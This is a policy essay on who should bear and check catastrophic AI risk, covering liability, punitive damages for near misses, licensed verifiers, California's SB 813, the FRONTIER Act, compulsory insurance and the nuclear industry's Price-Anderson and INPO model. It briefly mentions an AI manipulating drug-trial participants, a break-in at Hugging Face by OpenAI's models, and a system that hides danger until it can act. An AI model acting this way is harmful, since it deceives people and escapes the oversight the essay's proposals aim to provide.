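Even a developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would spend too little on safety research. Once a developer finds a better way to control a model, other companies can use the idea for free, as Weil notes in his 2024 essay. If the hypothetical precaution were a discovery that five similar developers could copy, each would gain $250 million a year from it but would prefer that one of the others paid for the research.

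Trout adds that much of the cost of safety research comes at the start, before anyone knows whether an idea will work. Refinements to existing training methods are less neglected, because they make the product better as well as safer. Research that would rethink how developers build powerful AI is most at risk. The neglect is partial, however. Developers do publish safety research that their rivals can read, because it helps them recruit and some of their staff believe in it.

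Competition also makes delay risky for developers. Investors have valued the leading start-ups at many times their revenue because they expect a few companies to dominate a huge market, and a start-up that falls behind may lose its backers. Its managers face that risk every week, while a disaster is unlikely to happen during their tenure. As evidence, Trout cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. OpenAI also disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling AI more capable than people.

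The companies' own safety frameworks are better evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited rivals as a reason to loosen their own. But a race can also increase spending on the kind of safety that customers notice, which may be one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Do fear and reputation fill the gap?

Founders care about more than their companies' assets. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who believe their product could kill them already have a reason to be careful, and courts could not add to it. Trout does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident.

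But the same belief can speed up the race. Someone who thinks that the first company to build very powerful AI will decide humanity's future has a strong reason to get there before a less careful rival. Founders also tend to be overconfident, and good intentions don't prevent misjudgments. Suppose each of ten well-meaning developers has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is about 40%. Trout calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse", a term from philosophy.

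Reputation has a similar weakness, because developers share it. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 turned the American public and regulators against the whole industry, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Rivals would likewise bear much of the damage from a careless AI developer's accident. This gives them good reason to police one another, but American nuclear operators began to do so seriously only after Three Mile Island.

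### Punitive damages for near misses

Compensation can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, when their systems cause smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. A court would order compensation for the victims and add punitive damages for the larger disaster that such a deceptive system might have caused.

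The scheme works only if near misses are common enough that the developer can pay the charge for each one. If there were 1,000 for each disaster, a court could charge the hypothetical developer a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, each time. The developer could pay that, and over the years it would face the full expected cost. If there were only ten, each charge would have to be $100 billion, twice what the developer owns. The scheme needs at least 20 near misses for each disaster here. It also assumes that precautions against disasters reduce near misses.

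The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 might count as a near miss. A court would have to estimate the chance that something similar could have ended in catastrophe, and the two sides' experts would surely disagree widely. A system that behaved well until it could do serious damage would give no warning, and Weil accepts that his proposal fails in that case. American courts would also face a constitutional limit. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, but Weil's scheme might need awards of thousands of times the compensation.

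Punitive damages could still deter moderately large disasters that can be foreseen from smaller accidents. But they would also give developers a reason to hide near misses, so the damages would need to be paired with strict reporting rules.

### Have insurers priced disasters well?

Cyber insurers have handled large events better than critics expected, according to Trout. In 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60%, so on these figures they had charged more than enough. Premiums then stayed stable for two years, and early reports after the CrowdStrike outage showed no sharp rise in prices either.

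The 2017 figure reflects little of the loss from NotPetya, however, because about 85% of that insured loss fell on property policies, which don't count towards cyber insurers' results. Trout also acknowledges that the profits came partly from exclusions and low limits. Insurers priced the part of the loss they had agreed to pay well. But an insurer that caps its share at $300 million can get its price exactly right and still have only $1.5 million a year at stake in the hypothetical precaution.

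### Statute and unprecedented risks

Lawmakers have no more experience of AI catastrophes than insurers do. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after the harm and safety rules before it: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

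For catastrophic AI risk, rules have an advantage over liability because developers may be unable to pay for the harm and may never be sued for it. Victims may be unable to show which model caused the harm, and after a large enough disaster the courts might not be working. The cost of enforcing rules is also less of an obstacle than usual, because there are few frontier developers to supervise. However, developers understand their models much better than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability.

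Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) concludes that a regulator who doesn't know each firm's risks will not get firms to take the right amount of care. Weil goes further in *Your AI Breaks It?* and argues that no set of rules could make frontier AI safe, short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level of ability. Strict rules in one country could also drive developers to another.

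Weil's claim is too strong if it means that rules can't help. Officials may not know how to make a model safe, but they can require a developer to guard its weights, test for known dangers and report what it finds. Those duties would reduce some risks even if they missed others. But the penalties need to be large enough to deter violations, and California's maximum fine of $1 million is trivial compared with a precaution that costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

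Safety rules also don't solve one of the problems in Shavell's 1986 paper. A developer that follows every rule pays nothing for the remaining danger, so it still has too much incentive to release a risky model. A regulator with the power to block risky releases could address this. CSIS reports that the Trump administration has used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. But export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, and they are a poor tool for judging whether a model is safe to release at home.

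## Can law and private assurance be combined to cover catastrophic risk?

Developers, customers and insurers would pay for only a small part of the protection that society should want, and officials know too little about AI models to write detailed safety rules alone. Several proposals deal with both problems by having the government require developers to undergo a private check or buy insurance, or reward them for doing so, while private specialists decide which safeguards are good enough.

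Whether a scheme combining law and private assurance would prevent disasters depends largely on who picks the assessor, who pays when damage exceeds the insurance cover, and whether anyone can stop a dangerous release.

### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet outcomes the government has set. A legislature might decide, for example, that a model must not give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Private bodies would apply for licences by showing how they would test for that. A developer would hire a licensed body to design and run the tests, and officials could withdraw the licence if the work proved poor.

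The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a combination in 2023, called "regulatory markets". Governments would require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find better methods. The reasoning, which Hadfield and Freedman explain in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, is that officials lack the technical knowledge to turn a public demand for safety into workable tests, and companies have no democratic authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

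Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version called "private governance", in which certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, has turned the idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

The reward removes some of the developer's reason to be careful. The hypothetical developer gained only $250 million a year by halving its 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because it could lose no more than its assets. If the disaster came from a customer's misuse and certification blocked the lawsuits, most of that gain would disappear, and the certifier's standard would have to replace the lost incentive. Ball's supporters can answer that victims would struggle to win such lawsuits anyway, so the public gives up little.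 An Ohio bill takes a middle course by having courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care, while letting victims overturn that presumption with evidence.

Competition among verifiers is the weaker part of the design. Hadfield and Freedman cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the private fire codes that states adopt as law. These cases support private expertise backed by law, but a broker who dislikes the authority's inspectors generally cannot switch to more lenient ones. An AI developer could choose among several verifiers, much as New York drivers chose among exhaust-testing stations, which passed more cars where they faced more competition.

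The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this. But a test that misses a rare danger produces the same clean result as a good test of a safe model, so officials would have to repeat some of the tests themselves, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. They would also need enough good verifiers to be able to close one.

### What the states enacted

California's SB 813 lost most of this design before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. In the first version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later version replaced the attorney general with a state commission that would write safety standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed amendments on 24 August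 that removed the commission and the standards, but it still opposed the bill.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. No developer has to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

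A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out audits that state law requires, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. California will therefore vet auditors, but it won't set the outcomes they check or make anyone use them. Demand could come from Illinois, which will require large developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028. A developer looking for a credible auditor might well pick one that California has designated.

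Connecticut kept more of the legal benefit of certification. An AI law it passed in spring 2026 created a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Five is a sensible number for a trial, but a small state will see few lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the pilot will mostly test whether verifiers do competent work and whether developers volunteer.

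Virginia's legislature told a joint commission on technology to study and recommend a way to license AI auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious version is in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties, each adding to the one before:

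| Developer | Threshold in the July bill | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor to check compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

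The duty on the largest companies goes further than the Illinois law, under which a developer can pass by following a weak framework. An IVO would judge the framework itself, with access to unredacted records at any time. Every six months, it would send its findings simultaneously to the developer and a new under secretary of commerce, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

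The standard the IVO would apply is less satisfactory. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Hadfield and Freedman want elected governments to make choices of this kind, such as how many lives faster drug discovery is worth. Commerce officials could narrow the standard by writing rules. Otherwise, each verifier would use its own judgment, and developers could look for one that valued the benefits highly.

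Each developer would be free to choose its own IVO. King expects verifiers to protect their reputations, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a thorough verifier is also likely to be slow and expensive, and it would lose business for the same reasons. The July bill would require Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. These reports might expose the problem but would not fix it.

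The cost of checking also makes verifiers dependent on developers. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that when METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that this changed METR's findings. But an investigator who can't afford the work without help from the developer under investigation will find it harder to press unwelcome questions. A levy on all large developers, paid into a common fund, would remove that dependence.

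Under the July bill, an IVO that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a fresh finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

The emergency power's weak point is the word "imminent". If an IVO concluded that a developer's safeguards were falling steadily behind its models, but no disaster was yet in sight, the secretary could not use the power. Fathom, one of the bill's main supporters, asked Congress to let officials press companies to close such gaps earlier.

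King found two gaps in the bill's thresholds. A company that spent far more than $10 billion on research but had not started selling would escape the strictest tier, which covers only companies that meet both the revenue and the spending tests. Officials could also raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

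The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state laws on auditing, reporting and transparency for frontier models. In August a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models in response to the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By early December Trahan had a revised version, and two rival bills had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Congress has perhaps a one-in-four chance of passing any of them by the end of 2027. The agreement among the drafts is encouraging,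 but Congress has never passed even a general law on data breaches.

### Compulsory insurance

The *AI Frontiers* essay proposes replacing the hired verifier with an insurer, which would lose its own capital if it accepted a dangerous developer.

Trout has the most developed plan, an insurance mandate that would apply to a few frontier developers, cover only named catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and require perhaps $2 billion of cover or more. Compulsory car insurance, by contrast, covers millions of drivers for modest sums. Trout also thinks insurance works best when the law holds one party responsible for an accident whether or not it was careless, because the insurer then knows what it is insuring.

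The developer could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the company would be paying itself and nobody outside it would gain a reason to check it. Trout would prefer a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own jointly. A single insurer can't lose business to a rival with an easier questionnaire, as cyber insurers did for two decades. A mutual's members would also pay for one another's disasters.

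Trout estimates that private insurers would not supply much more than $500 million of cover for catastrophic AI risk, though the largest companies can buy far more for risks that insurers understand better. A requirement to carry $2 billion of cover would therefore probably force developers to pool their own money.

Even $2 billion is small compared with the harm. An insurer with that much at stake would value the invented precaution at $10 million a year, but the precaution costs $1 billion. The policy also doesn't increase the total at stake, because the developer could already have paid the first $2 billion itself. The mandate would add money only for developers with less than $2 billion in assets. A lack of assets is a real concern with start-ups, but not with the invented company.

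So the case for the mandate rests more on insurers' expertise and managers' mistakes than on money. Founders who are overconfident, or rushing to beat a rival, might ignore a 1% chance of ruin that an underwriter would take seriously. The insurer could refuse cover until they fixed a specific weakness, and they could not legally operate without it. That is a lot of power for a private body. If the insurer were a mutual, a developer's rivals would be deciding whether it could stay in business, and they might refuse cover for commercial reasons. A public regulator would have to hear appeals, and Congress would probably have to exempt the arrangement from competition law.

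### Catastrophe bonds and a state backstop

Investors could supply part of the missing money through catastrophe bonds. An insurer sells a bond and holds the proceeds in a safe account. If a defined disaster happens, the insurer keeps the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back, with high interest. The market developed to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and now has more than $50 billion of bonds outstanding. The British insurer Beazley had raised $510 million of cyber cover this way by September 2024.

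For AI, the bond would need a trigger that nobody could dispute. A hurricane bond can depend on wind speed, but an AI bond might depend on proof that a particular model helped a terrorist, which could take years to establish. Investors also like hurricane bonds because storms don't usually move stock markets, whereas an AI catastrophe might wipe out the value of their other investments. Bondholders also don't inspect developers. Regulators and the public could still learn from the price of cover against one developer's models, because a rise would show that investors were worried.

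A government can pay more than any market, but it can also make moral hazard worse. Congress created a federal terrorism insurance programme after the attacks of September 2001. The programme, which has never had to pay, covers 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible, up to a yearly cap of $100 billion for the whole programme. It charges nothing in advance and recovers money later through surcharges on policyholders, so it does little to reward careful building owners.

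In 2024 Trout proposed charging developers a fee in advance that matches their risk. If the government covered the whole $1 trillion disaster, a fair fee for the hypothetical developer would be 1% of that, or $10 billion a year. The precaution would halve the risk and so the fee, saving the developer $5 billion a year, which is also what the precaution is worth to society. The developer would therefore spend $1 billion on it. The fee works even if the disaster would leave nobody to sue, because the developer pays before anything happens.

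In theory this closes the whole gap, but officials would have to know both the risk and how much the precaution reduces it. Trout suggested surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. If the survey put the risk at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the precaution would save only $500 million and the developer would skip it. A developer facing a $10 billion bill would also lobby hard for a low estimate.

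### How nuclear power did it

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for an industry that could cause more harm than its companies could pay for. In the 1950s, private insurers would offer American reactor owners only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited owners' liability to the total. Later amendments replaced the government's share with money from the industry.

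| Layer | Who pays for harm outside the plant | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | All reactor owners, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total |
| Beyond the limit | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed sum |

Owners would pay the second layer in instalments of about $25 million a year for each reactor. The operator's insurance covers the liability of whichever supplier or contractor was at fault, and in a serious accident the operator gives up most of the usual legal defences. In 2024, Congress extended the system for another 40 years.

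American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants, and their ratings affect premiums. It also puts part of each premium in a reserve and returns what is left after ten years, so owners share the benefit of a good record. For the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

That accident prompted the industry to set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, teams that include engineers from other companies spend weeks at each plant and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can see which of their peers is putting the others at risk. The mutual that insures plants against damage to their own equipment considers the grades when setting premiums.

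INPO also needed the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had warned Philadelphia Electric for years about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the top two executives left in 1988. Peer pressure had failed on its own but helped once the plant was closed and losing money.

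Safety did improve. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO deserves part of the credit, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some plants later passed to companies that profited directly from running them more reliably. No one can say how much each contributed.

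The American system does not cover the worst case either. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including dismantling the plant, at more than $150 billion, around ten times the American limit. Owners also pay the same into the second layer for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one, so it encourages care only through the pressure owners put on one another.

### What AI lacks

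A second layer for AI would add real money, unlike the $2 billion mandate. Suppose a law made each of six developers pay up to $10 billion towards a disaster that any of them caused. A developer's five rivals would together have up to $50 billion at stake, so the hypothetical precaution would be worth $250 million a year to them, as much as to the developer itself. That would double the private incentive to $500 million, still only half of the precaution's $1 billion cost. The larger benefit might be that rivals would demand to inspect one another.

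AI developers would find peer inspection much harder than American electric utilities did. In the 1980s, most of those utilities had local monopolies, and state regulators let them pass reasonable costs on to customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could carry away ideas worth billions. Neutral inspectors bound by strict confidentiality rules could reduce that problem.

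Reactors also change slowly, and engineers know the main ways they fail. A new AI model can behave in ways its developer did not predict, and it may be obsolete before a two-year inspection cycle ends. A plant accident is easy to see and starts in one place, whereas thieves who copy a model can use it anywhere and leave no sign.

The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is that nobody may build or run an American reactor without a federal licence. INPO and the insurers developed alongside a regulator that could close a plant, but a developer that rejected an AI version of INPO could keep releasing models.

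AI does share two of the industry's advantages. There are few frontier developers, and an accident at one would hurt the rest.

### Picking the checker, paying and stopping a release

| Design | Who picks the checker? | Who pays beyond the limit? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private governance | The developer, if it joins | Victims, where the shield applies | Nobody |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Victims, once the developer's assets run out | Nobody |
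| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, from a licensed list | Victims, once the developer's assets run out | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Trout's insurance mandate | The joint insurer checks its members | The developer, then victims | The insurer, by refusing cover |
| Nuclear power | The regulator, the insurance pool and INPO all inspect | Other owners, then whoever Congress decides | The regulator |

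In the nuclear industry, owners can't choose a lenient inspector, and a public body can act on what the inspectors find. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would partly provide the second protection for AI, but it wouldn't stop developers from choosing a lenient verifier. Letting officials assign each developer's verifier and pay it from a common levy would be a small change to the text, but it would greatly change the verifier's incentives.

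None of the AI laws or bills would create a fund for victims. Lawmakers seem to have focused on prevention, which is reasonable for disasters that money can't repair. But a shared fund would also prevent harm by giving developers a reason to watch one another.

The table omits regulatory markets because the outline for them leaves each answer to the government that adopts them. If a government made verification a condition of sale, as Hadfield and Clark intended, a failed test would block a release.

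### Do private schemes crowd out public ones?

Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding law by making it look as if someone is already in charge. In nuclear power, for example, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1982 to set requirements for training plant staff. The commission instead issued a policy statement relying on INPO's training programme. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough, and the commission adopted a binding rule in 1993.

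The same history supports the opposite view. The rule that eventually emerged followed the approach INPO had tested, so the private programme delayed the law but also improved it. Supporters of private schemes argue more generally that people can learn from a voluntary scheme which checks are affordable and which are useless before a legislature makes any of them compulsory. In Britain, for example, three of the 13 guidelines in the code for connected devices became law after officials saw that most manufacturers ignored the voluntary version. California's SB 53 likewise turned frameworks that developers had invented into a legal duty.

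Lawmakers can learn from a trial only if they can see its results. INPO's confidential grades would therefore be a poor model, as would verifiers' reports that only the developer reads. California will require designated IVOs to report on their methods every year, but it will not require them to publish what they find at each company.

Public officials also need enough expertise to judge private verifiers' results, and private verification could make that expertise look unnecessary. An earlier, nearly 300-page draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal government's own AI testing centre. The sponsors left that out of the July bill, although they cut many other things too. King, who supports private verifiers, still wants Congress to fund the centre so that officials have trusted methods of their own. New York is also moving towards public testing.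 In November 2026, *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that a state research centre would independently check AI companies' work.
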